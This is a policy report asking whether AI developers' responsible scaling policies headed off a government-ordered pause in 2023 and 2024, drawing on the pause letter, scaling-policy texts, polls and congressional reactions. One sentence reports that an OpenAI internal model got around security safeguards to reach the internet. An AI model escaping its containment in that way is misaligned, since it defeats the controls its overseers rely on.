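# Would governments have taken up an AI pause in 2023 and 2024 without responsible scaling policies?

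## The preemption charge and the question it raises

A responsible scaling policy (or "scaling policy") is a voluntary document in which an AI developer names the capabilities that would make its models dangerous, lists the safeguards each would require, and promises to hold back if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September 2023, and several of its competitors later published their own. Six months before Anthropic's policy, thousands of researchers and executives had signed an open letter asking for a halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, by government order if necessary, but no government ordered one.

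Critics of the companies argue that responsible scaling policies diverted political pressure that would otherwise have produced a pause, or at least stricter law. This preemption charge is about how 2023 and 2024 would have gone without the policies, so polls, bills, summit texts and officials' own words are only indirect evidence for or against it. Any assessment of the charge therefore depends heavily on exactly what it claims.

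### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. Governments, meanwhile, would set up a dedicated regulator, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

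Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that a halt could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, since most researchers treat computation as a good proxy for a model's power. The non-profit conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped that the proposal would help channel political will towards it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who had advised on the text, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the hope of companies slowing down was "slim". He said he had signed to alert the public and speed up regulation.

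The letter's wording complicates the preemption charge. It asked companies to pause first and turned to governments only as a fallback, so voluntary restraint was part of what the campaign wanted from the start. It also combined the moratorium with a long list of milder measures. An official who took up auditing or liability after reading the letter was responding to it without moving any closer to a pause. The term "pause demand" is best reserved for a call for governments to stop, for a time or indefinitely, the training of AI systems beyond a stated level.

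### What a scaling policy promises

The standard definition comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under this definition, a scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until the safeguards improve.

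According to METR, a good responsible scaling policy has five components. Limits are the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe. Protections are the safeguards the developer needs in the meantime. Evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs. Response is readiness to pause if capabilities pass the limits and the safeguards cannot catch up quickly. Accountability covers how outsiders can check compliance and object to rule changes.

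Suppose, for example, that a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a bioweapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could extract that help and that no thief could copy the model. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to stop developing further models with the same ability until its security improved.

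Anthropic (2023) turned this idea into a series of "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of pathogen laboratories. The company placed Claude 2 on level 2. A model belongs on level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to tighten security before training such a model and to have experts test it intensively before release. It also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would lead to a "race to the top" among competitors and offer "useful inspiration to policymakers".

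So the letter and the policy both contain a pause, but the two pauses differ in almost every particular.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | Every developer working beyond GPT-4 | Anthropic alone |
| What triggers the halt | Nothing further; it starts at once | A model nears a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready |
| Who decides | The companies together, or else governments | Anthropic, whose board must approve changes to the policy |
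| When it ends | After at least six months, with no stated end condition | When the required safeguards are in place |

METR's staff wrote that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately, and that they did not intend scaling policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". They revised the paragraph containing that wording on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that METR would seem to endorse conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. People who followed the idea closely therefore feared substitution within six weeks of the first policy. Their fear makes the preemption charge plausible for its time, but does not show that it is true.

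### From the letter to Seoul

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 21 July 2023: seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sign up to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promise such things as security testing before release, but no halt to training. Eight more companies join on 12 September.
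- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first scaling policy. METR's general account follows a week later.
- November 2023: the British government hosts an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It has its own name for the approach, which the company took up in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply that singles out the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.
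- 18 December 2023: OpenAI follows. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company may not develop a model further if its risk remains "critical" after safeguards.
- 17 May 2024: Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, present Google DeepMind's version. Its safeguards centre on security and deployment.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies agree to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promise in the extreme case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

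Anthropic published its policy 181 days after the letter, a gap about as long as the pause the signatories wanted. Any government action on a pause during that time came before any company had published a scaling policy. This dividing line is not exact, because the idea of responsible scaling was circulating before Anthropic published its policy. By 26 September, METR could already cite a California state senator and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, discussing the idea in public.

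When ministers met at Bletchley in November 2023, Anthropic's scaling policy was the only one of its kind in force at a leading developer. If scaling policies relieved political pressure that month, the relief came from one company's document and the expectation that others would follow.

Eleven more companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), but on 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of its higher safety requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action, and that government action had been slow. Companies have nonetheless delayed training voluntarily this year. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and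 that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to govern the pace of development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The charge as a chain of claims

The bluntest criticism of scaling policies came from Control AI, a campaign group that started in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes them as ostensibly cautious documents that would let laboratories scale up their models "without limits or guardrails". Others disliked the name. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that the phrase presupposes that responsible scaling is possible and that a laboratory should keep going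 by default. Some supporters made arguments that the critics could use. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocacy lacked a coherent policy position, and that scaling policies were the concrete proposal that needed public support.

None of this amounts to the preemption charge yet. A policy can be weak, badly named and oversold without having changed what any government did. For that, four claims have to be true together:

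1. Demand: voters, experts or campaigners wanted governments to impose a pause, and wanted it enough for politicians to feel it.
2. Openness: officials with the power to act were willing to consider one.
3. Relief: scaling policies lowered the pressure, because officials, or the people pressing them, came to regard the policies as good enough.
4. No substitute: nothing else would have lowered the pressure in their absence.

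The charge fails if any one of these conditions does not hold. If there was no demand for a pause, the policies had no pressure to reduce. If officials had no interest in a pause, the policies at most reduced pressure that would not have led to one. If officials barely knew about the policies, or knew about them and refused a pause for other reasons, the policies did not relieve the pressure on them. And if the White House commitments, rivalry with China or reluctance to burden a growing industry would have prevented a pause anyway, governments would not have adopted one without scaling policies either.

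Some of these claims are easier to test than others. Polls can roughly measure demand, and officials' speeches, votes and bills are on record. The claim about relief is harder to test because it is about why someone did not act. The last claim is harder still because it concerns the separate effects of causes that acted together.

A more modest version of the charge is that responsible scaling policies preempted stricter law, rather than a pause. Officials might have balked at a moratorium but still been ready for licensing or mandatory audits, so this version could be true even if the one about a pause is false. Evidence for one version does not automatically support the other.

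Defenders of the policies dispute the direction of the effect as well as its size. The charge assumes a substitution effect, in which voluntary restraint lowers the demand for binding rules. But voluntary restraint can also have a stepping-stone effect, by giving lawmakers a model to make binding or a promise to hold companies to. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is evidence of a stepping-stone effect, though a limited one. By Anthropic's own account, those laws took from the policies the requirement that developers create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is much weaker than a moratorium. Both effects could also occur, on different officials or at different times, in which case only the balance between them matters.

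### Two versions of the world without scaling policies

The narrow counterfactual removes scaling policies and keeps the other voluntary commitments. The White House still has its fifteen signatories by mid-September 2023 and the British government still holds its summit, but Anthropic never publishes its policy, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind follows with its own. The counterfactual must also remove the Seoul commitments, at least in the form they took, because the companies there promised to write frameworks of this kind.

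Taken literally, the charge is about this narrow version, where the "no substitute" claim is hardest to defend. The July commitments had already given officials a reason to wait if they wanted one. A critic can fairly reply that those commitments contained no promise to stop training, so only scaling policies directly addressed the demand for a pause. But this reply works only if officials were considering that demand closely enough for the difference to matter.

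The broad counterfactual removes every voluntary safety commitment by AI developers. This helps the critic's case, since no company promise is left to reassure anyone, but the scenario is much harder to picture. Government officials sought the July commitments themselves, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as an "important bridge to government action". An administration that asks companies for promises has already decided not to compel them yet. For there to be no promises, either the companies must have refused to give them or the administration must never have asked. Refusal might well have provoked tougher law. An administration that never asked would have had different views on regulation to begin with, and those views, rather than the missing promises, would explain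 what it did next.

### Five steps of traction

Words such as "momentum" and "interest" make it easy to overrate how far a proposal got. Traction, meaning how far a demand gets in government, has five steps:

1. Noticed: an official or legislator mentions the demand.
2. Endorsed: an official speaks in favour of it.
3. Tabled: somebody introduces it as a bill or motion.
4. Adopted: a committee, a chamber or a summit approves it.
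5. Binding: it takes legal effect.

A hearing at which legislators question a signatory of the pause letter puts the demand on the lowest step, however much publicity it gets. Some steps are harder to reach than others. A single legislator can introduce a motion that has no chance of passing, whereas adoption takes a majority, or near-unanimity at a summit. The scale measures only the demand for a pause. A bill on licensing or transparency may reach the top step without advancing that demand, although it does count towards the version of the charge that concerns stricter law.

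### What each side should expect to find

If the preemption charge is right, demand for a pause should have been growing before scaling policies appeared on 19 September 2023, with some officials moving from noticing the idea to endorsing it and perhaps drafting something. After that date, demand should have stopped growing, and officials who declined a pause should have cited scaling policies as a reason. Interest in a pause should also have weakened more in Britain, whose government adopted the idea of scaling policies under a name of its own, than in places where hardly anyone in politics had heard of them.

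If the defenders are right, officials were unenthusiastic about a pause from the beginning and gave the same reasons before and after September 2023: competition with China, economic growth, and doubts about enforcement. Lawmakers who mentioned scaling policies should mostly have used them as a template or a minimum. Pause proposals should have continued after that date at about the rate we would expect from other events.

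If officials did not cite scaling policies, that counts against the preemption charge but does not disprove it. Pressure for a pause can fade without anyone recording why, and a minister does not have to reject a proposal that nobody is pressing any more. An official who did cite a company's policy may have already decided against a pause and used the policy as a polite excuse, so the quotation could wrongly suggest that the policy had relieved the pressure. Evidence from before the policies existed largely avoids both problems, so it is worth more than anything officials said later.

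If Anthropic's promise had been reducing pressure for government restrictions, that pressure should have risen after the company dropped the promise in February 2026. Lotz does report that calls for new restrictions on AI development are building in Washington, but too much else changed in the same months to settle whether the promise had been holding them back. Models became far more capable, and OpenAI's September delay came after one of its internal models got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

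### Twice as likely and still remote

Even a critic who establishes all four claims has shown only that scaling policies lowered the chance of a pause, not by how much. Estimates of the reduction can seem to contradict each other when one is relative and the other is absolute.

Take an illustration with invented numbers. A moratorium has to clear three hurdles: a government proposes it, the legislature passes it, and it survives lobbying and legal challenge to take effect. Let the chances be 10%, 10% and 20%, each on the assumption that the moratorium has cleared the hurdles before. The chance of clearing all three is

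0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Now suppose that scaling policies had halved the chance at the first hurdle, so that without them it would have been 20%. The result becomes

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Critics of scaling policies can truthfully say that a moratorium would have been twice as likely without them, but defenders are also right that in 996 cases out of 1,000 there would have been no moratorium anyway. Even if the government had been certain to propose one, the total probability of a moratorium would have been only 2%.

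If the chances of clearing the three hurdles are instead 50%, 50% and 40%, the overall chance is 10%, and doubling the first raises it to 20%, a substantial increase. The absolute damage that scaling policies could have done therefore depends mostly on the hurdles they did not affect, so the attitudes of legislators and ministers matter more here than the text of the policies.

The critic has two good replies. First, the chances of clearing each hurdle may rise together. Public pressure strong enough to double the first chance might double the others as well, which would raise the total eightfold, from 0.2% to a still small 1.6%. Second, small chances can matter when the stakes are large enough. Someone who thinks that unchecked AI development could kill everyone may reasonably care about a 0.2% chance of a pause. That is a reason to regret losing even a slim chance, but it doesn't support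 the claim that governments would otherwise have taken up a pause.

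## What polls in 2023 and 2024 said about a pause

In 2023, most Americans with an opinion on pausing AI development supported it. Most polls found between two and three supporters for every opponent, and one found five. These results appear to show the demand that the preemption charge requires, although few people worried much about AI, hardly anyone ranked it among the country's main problems, and only one of the questions about a pause mentioned legal force.

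### What the pollsters asked

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a worldwide pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked respondents about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which 41% strongly supported and 28% somewhat supported.

Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 adults, but gave them a short statement from technology leaders on each side. It found no difference between Democrats and Republicans on the pause, although Democrats were keener on a federal regulator. Neither poll's question specified who would do the pausing, and Rethink Priorities suggested that some people may have had a self-imposed pause in mind. That would be closer to what the letter first asked of the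 companies than to a government moratorium.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for government action on the extreme risks of AI, commissioned YouGov to ask 1,001 voters about a "legally enforced pause". The institute reported that about half were in favour and a quarter against, with Republicans in favour by two to one. Of the American poll questions from 2023, this one is closest to the government pause considered in this report.

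AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list last updated in January 2024, gives exact figures for this poll and several others. Those others include two repeats of YouGov's pause question and a poll by the consultancy Public First on banning AI research outright.

In Britain, Control AI commissioned a YouGov poll shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported in its newsletter that 74% of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. These figures deserve less weight than the American ones because the newsletter gave neither the sample size nor the question wording, and both organizations wanted a moratorium.

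| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, via AI Impacts | March 2023; 2,052 Americans | "Banning new research into AI" | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023; 1,000 US citizens | The same pause, in three wordings | 57–61% | 19–22% |
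| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 US adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI research, after a statement from each side | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov, via AI Impacts | June 2023; 2,000 Americans | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 56% | 20% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, via AI Impacts | 18–21 July 2023; 1,001 US voters | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |
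| YouGov, via AI Impacts | August 2023; 1,000 US citizens | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58% | 19% |
| YouGov for Control AI, via the Campaign for AI Safety | October 2023; Britons | Global ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% | Not reported |

Vaguer questions about slowing down drew larger majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 72% wanted to slow AI down and about one in ten wanted to speed it up. Some 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", a phrase that covers everything from a moratorium to a modest delay.

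### What moves the answer

YouGov's first question mentioned only the people who wanted a pause. A few days later, YouGov tested whether this had influenced the answers by randomly assigning 1,000 citizens to one of three versions. With no preamble, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it. With the original preamble about the letter, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. When a third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, 60% supported the pause and 20% opposed it.

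YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but only about 330 people answered each version. Each figure therefore has a margin of error of roughly five points, and the test could have detected only a large effect. Comparing the two polls is more informative. The same question with the same preamble drew 69% support on 3 April and 61% the following week. By then the letter was old news, and the second poll left out non-citizens and asked about nine possible causes of human extinction before the pause. If changes like these can lower support by eight points, many people probably did not hold firm views.

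Rethink Priorities attributed its own lower figure of 51% to more neutral framing. Its respondents could also choose a neutral answer, and 20% did.

The alternative that a question offers matters far more. The clearest demonstration is the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which in June 2026 asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three policies, choosing between two at a time. The policies were no regulation of AI systems, mandatory guardrails (compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models), and a ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems until research had shown that it would be safe.

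| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% to 8% |
| Guardrails or ban | Guardrails, 66% to 21% |

So the same people favored a ban by almost four to one or opposed it by three to one, depending on what other options they were given. Yet 82% of them also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which amounts to a conditional ban. In its report on the poll, the AI Policy Institute (2026) concluded that most voters want safe deployment "rather than an outright ban or a total laissez-faire approach".

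These results give the preemption charge some support, because they show that a moderate option can draw support away from a ban. But the moderate option in the question was compulsory. When the institute asked voters to choose between voluntary and required government review of new models, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary. Most voters wanted the alternative to a ban to be a law, and would have found a company's promise a poor substitute.

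The 2023 polls fit the same pattern, though none offered such a direct choice. In the Public First poll, twice as many people thought banning AI research was a bad idea as thought it was a good one, but respondents favoured a new regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by 50% to 23%. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 64% supported licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models and 13% opposed them, a much wider margin than for the legally enforced pause. On this evidence, the public was more willing to accept the stricter law that scaling policies may have preempted than a moratorium.

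Mentioning China might reduce support for a pause, since rivalry with China is a standard argument against slowing down, but none of YouGov's three wordings mentioned it. Two of them described a worldwide pause, so supporters may have assumed that China would stop too. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, said in the institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* that voters were worried about AI's advance "but not about the U.S falling behind China". However, voters in the poll he was presenting were not indifferent to rivalry with China, since 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing.

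Later polls suggest that majorities still support caution when the question mentions China, at least when the caution is vague. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported for Fox News that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, though a careful approach need not include a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 55% supported shared international safety standards after reading, among other arguments, that China might carry on without restrictions, while 65% supported formal safety review in a question that did not mention China. These policies differ too much for the gap to show the effect of mentioning China. Measuring that effect would require asking about the same pause with and without the mention.

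### A low priority

Fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in 2023, according to Gallup polling cited in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). When Fox News asked voters in 2023 how concerned they were about each of 16 issues, AI came thirteenth.

AI was not a leading concern, even among dangers to humanity. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, but AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. When it asked how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. More people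 expected AI to do good than harm, by 48% to 31%.

Advocates of a slowdown took the majorities as a mandate. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, from August 2023, the AI Policy Institute told policymakers to legislate if they didn't want to be "out of touch with Americans". It pointed out that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. Critics of scaling policies can argue from this that the public got self-regulation despite distrusting it and wanting AI slowed down.

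Sceptics reply that agreeing with a pollster is easy, since respondents did not have to give up a tax cut, a job or another cause to support a pause. Rethink Priorities warned that questions about such an unfamiliar subject might elicit "pseudo-opinions", and thought there might be little mass appeal for more extreme positions. The AI Policy Institute itself conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". The October newsletter that reported 60% support in Britain for a global ban also promoted a British petition for a worldwide moratorium on AI development, which had 48 signatures. The petition was a small effort with little publicity, but the contrast shows that support in a poll may not lead to action.

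The main parties did not expect a pause to win votes either. In the United States, neither Donald Trump nor Kamala Harris ran on a pause in 2024. In Britain, Labour announced a tougher line on AI during the Bletchley summit, eight months before it won the general election. Hayward explained in *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI* that Labour wanted companies to report to a regulator before training models above a certain capability. Companies could have done this without stopping anything. Hayward cited a Survation poll in which 71% wanted technology companies to put quality and safety first even if it took longer, but Hayward still expected the cost of living and the economy to dominate the coming year in politics.

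The sceptics have the stronger argument about voters. Politicians rarely feel much pressure over an issue that fewer than one voter in a hundred puts first. Critics reasonably reply that governments often legislate on subjects few voters think about. When voters are inattentive, more influence goes to experts, lobbyists and campaigners, who are also the people most likely to have read a scaling policy and felt reassured. But this reply relies on demand from a small group of insiders rather than the public, so the large majorities in the polls no longer lend the critics' case much support.

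### Before and after the first scaling policy

YouGov's question about a six-month pause is the best measure of how demand changed before the first scaling policy. Support was 57% in April on the version without a preamble, 56% in June and 58% in August. Strong support rose over the summer from 30% to 36%, which favours the critics, although YouGov sampled Americans generally in June and only citizens in August. Overall, demand was broad and steady during this period.

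YouGov does not appear to have asked the question again after scaling policies existed. The AI Impacts list has no later repeat, though it has few entries for the last months of 2023. There is therefore no before-and-after comparison, which would be the most direct test of the charge.

The nearest substitute is the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, in which the institute put several of its 2023 questions to 1,053 people on 3 May. The results don't give the year, but it was probably 2024, because the institute ran its first poll in July 2023 and weighted this one to the 2020 election. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their policies. The figures below give the share in favour or agreeing, then the share against.

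| Statement or policy | 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Good if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed | 62–26 (July) | 50–33 |
| Technology executives can't be trusted to self-regulate | 82–13 (July) | 73–14 |
| "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" | 55–39 (July) | 53–39 |
| Restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing | 73–9 (September) | 61–10 |

Support for stopping or slowing AI fell by 12 points and distrust of self-regulation by nine, as the preemption charge predicts, but much of the decline probably reflects a change of panel. YouGov drew the 2023 respondents from its own panel of voters, whereas the later respondents came from other web panels with different weighting, and more of them answered that they did not know. Support for the restrictions on Chinese companies also fell by 12 points, although scaling policies gave nobody a reason to change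 their mind about those.

Some of the fall in support may be real, because outright disagreement with stopping or slowing AI rose by seven points, which a less opinionated sample would not explain. A real fall would still have many possible causes, including President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit, both of which were far more prominent than a company's policy document.

Other measures moved the opposite way or hardly at all. In June 2023, 35% of Americans told YouGov that AI would have negative effects on society, and by late August it was 40%. Two YouGov polls from the same week in March 2024 put the figure at 44% (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024) and 41% (*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The rise is approximate because the answer options varied a little, but there is no sign that the public had become less worried. In the poll on regulation,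 only 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that companies developing AI would do so responsibly, and 61% had little or none.

If scaling policies reduced public support for a pause, the effect should be clearest in Britain, whose government had taken up the idea of such policies. Control AI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults that January, in which 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Control AI's figure for a global ban in October 2023 was also 60%. The comparison is weak evidence, because the wording probably differed and a campaign group sponsored both polls, but it shows no visible drop in support after fifteen months of company frameworks.

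None of these polls asked whether people had heard of scaling policies, but most probably had not. Even in March 2024, 34% of Americans said they never used AI tools and another 17% weren't sure whether they did, so few must have been familiar with one developer's rules for its own future models. Scaling policies cannot have directly reassured people who had not heard of them, though they may have done so indirectly, through news coverage or politicians who sounded less worried.

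The White House commitments of July 2023 were much better publicised, and Ipsos asked about them within days. According to AI Impacts, 48% of respondents trusted the companies to keep their promises and 42% did not, while 71% wanted Congress to turn the promises into legal requirements and 16% disagreed. Most respondents still wanted a law after reading about the voluntary commitments, so the commitments seem more likely to have built support for regulation than to have reduced it. However, Ipsos had no comparison group that had not heard of the commitments, and only an experiment can show what people would have wanted without hearing about them.

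No poll can settle whether scaling policies lowered public support for a pause. Even a perfect series of polls like these would test only part of the claim that the policies reduced pressure for a pause, because these polls surveyed the general public and the pressure may have eased among ministers, their advisers and campaigners.

### Opinion since 2024

A pause still had majority support as more companies adopted frameworks. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it. This question described more powerful systems than YouGov's and gave the pause a purpose, so the two results do not show a trend. The Verasight result does show that supporters of a pause could still outnumber opponents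 by about four to one almost two years after Anthropic's first policy.

Public First (2025), however, reported less enthusiasm than before for specific AI policies, with more people calling them bad ideas, and found Americans torn over whether slowing AI development was possible. This is the best later evidence of weakening demand. But doubt about whether anyone can slow AI down is hard to attribute to scaling policies, because the companies that wrote them were promising to slow down when necessary.

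General unease about AI has grown. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Yet Gallup (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, slightly down from the previous year but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

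Salience has probably risen as well, although the evidence is less direct than Gallup's question about the most important problem. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, and 15% a less important one. AI has also become a visible local issue. Around the same time, 60% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they would oppose building data centres in their own communities. This opposition puts immediate pressure on local politicians, which the 2023 majorities for a six-month pause did not, but it is not a demand to stop training AI models.

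The timing of this shift is another way to test the preemption charge. Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy, the best known of these policies, included a central promise to pause. Later in 2025, YouGov reported that more Americans feared AI would end the human race, and more expected it to harm society, than in March of that year. Public concern rose while the promise was still in place, so the promise was evidently not enough to prevent that.

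## How Congress and the White House answered the pause call in 2023

For the first 181 days after the pause letter, there was no responsible scaling policy to reassure American officials. This period is the closest thing to a direct test of the charge that scaling policies preempted a pause, and hardly any officials backed a pause during it. One congressman agreed with the letter, several legislators and defence officials rejected it, and the White House changed the subject. Nobody in Congress or the administration appears to have proposed a moratorium.

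### The first reactions

The letter made headlines in the last days of March 2023, about a week after its date. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, told Fox News that a pause would hold back the United States unless China showed evidence that it was pausing too. He thought a pause might put the country "six months to a year" behind its adversaries, and he doubted that anyone could enforce it abroad. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, also expected adversaries and "unscrupulous actors" to carry on. He added that AI's benefits would almost certainly far outweigh its costs.

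Rounds was somewhat open to persuasion. He called the signatories "really bright people" and wanted to hear what they hoped to accomplish in six months. A pause that verifiably included China might have met his main concern. The letter called for a verifiable pause by every key developer but did not explain how to bring China in.

The clearest endorsement came from Brian Mast, a Florida Republican. In Fox News' *Congress weighs in*, Mast said Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was "looking to put the brakes on, and I agree with it". The pause demand barely reaches the second step of the traction scale, endorsement by an official, because Mast was asked whether companies should pause and did not ask the government to stop anybody. Two other representatives answered the same question but moved straight on to other subjects, Victoria Spartz to data privacy and Marcus Molinaro to "appropriate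 guardrails".

Two senators urged caution without backing a halt. J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, was inclined to trust the technologists' warnings, but told Fox News it was "way too early" to say what Congress should do. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, thought Congress might eventually create an agency, but that in the near term it would be important "for tech to police itself".

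Bennet's remark is the best evidence for the critics from these weeks, because he treated self-restraint by companies as a stopgap in place of law. But he made it almost six months before Anthropic published its policy, so he already expected companies to police themselves and did not need a scaling policy to give him a reason to wait.

The White House neither accepted nor rejected the demand. According to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, told reporters that a "comprehensive process" was under way to deal with AI's risks and opportunities. She also said that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding guide from the previous year, addressed a number of the letter's concerns. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* noted that she did not say whether the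 administration would urge Congress to regulate. The Independent reported that she and several others in the room chuckled when a reporter read out one researcher's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die".

This matters for the "no substitute" part of the preemption charge, the claim that nothing else would have relieved the pressure. In March 2023 the administration could already answer the letter with existing government documents, without committing to anything new.

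Defence officials were blunter. General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, said that America's "tenuous" advantage over China in AI would weaken if the leading companies halted development, according to MeriTalk. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected a six-month pause at a conference in early May. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quoted him as saying, "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas." He also suggested that a global halt would be almost impossible to implement, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). Three weeks later he made the same case at another conference. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) covered his remarks as a warning about losing the lead to China or Russia.

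### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Senators discussed the pause most directly on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Judiciary subcommittee. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wanted to write the first rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, among the documents Blumenthal submitted. But thirteen senators questioned the witnesses, on subjects including jobs, elections and country music, before anyone mentioned the letter.

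In the second round of questions, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he worried about lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He then asked each witness whether the signatories were right to call for a six-month moratorium.

Marcus first corrected Hawley, who had described a halt to all AI development, by pointing out that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. But he did not defend this narrower halt either. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather restrict deployment, so that no company could release a system to 100 million people without outside review.

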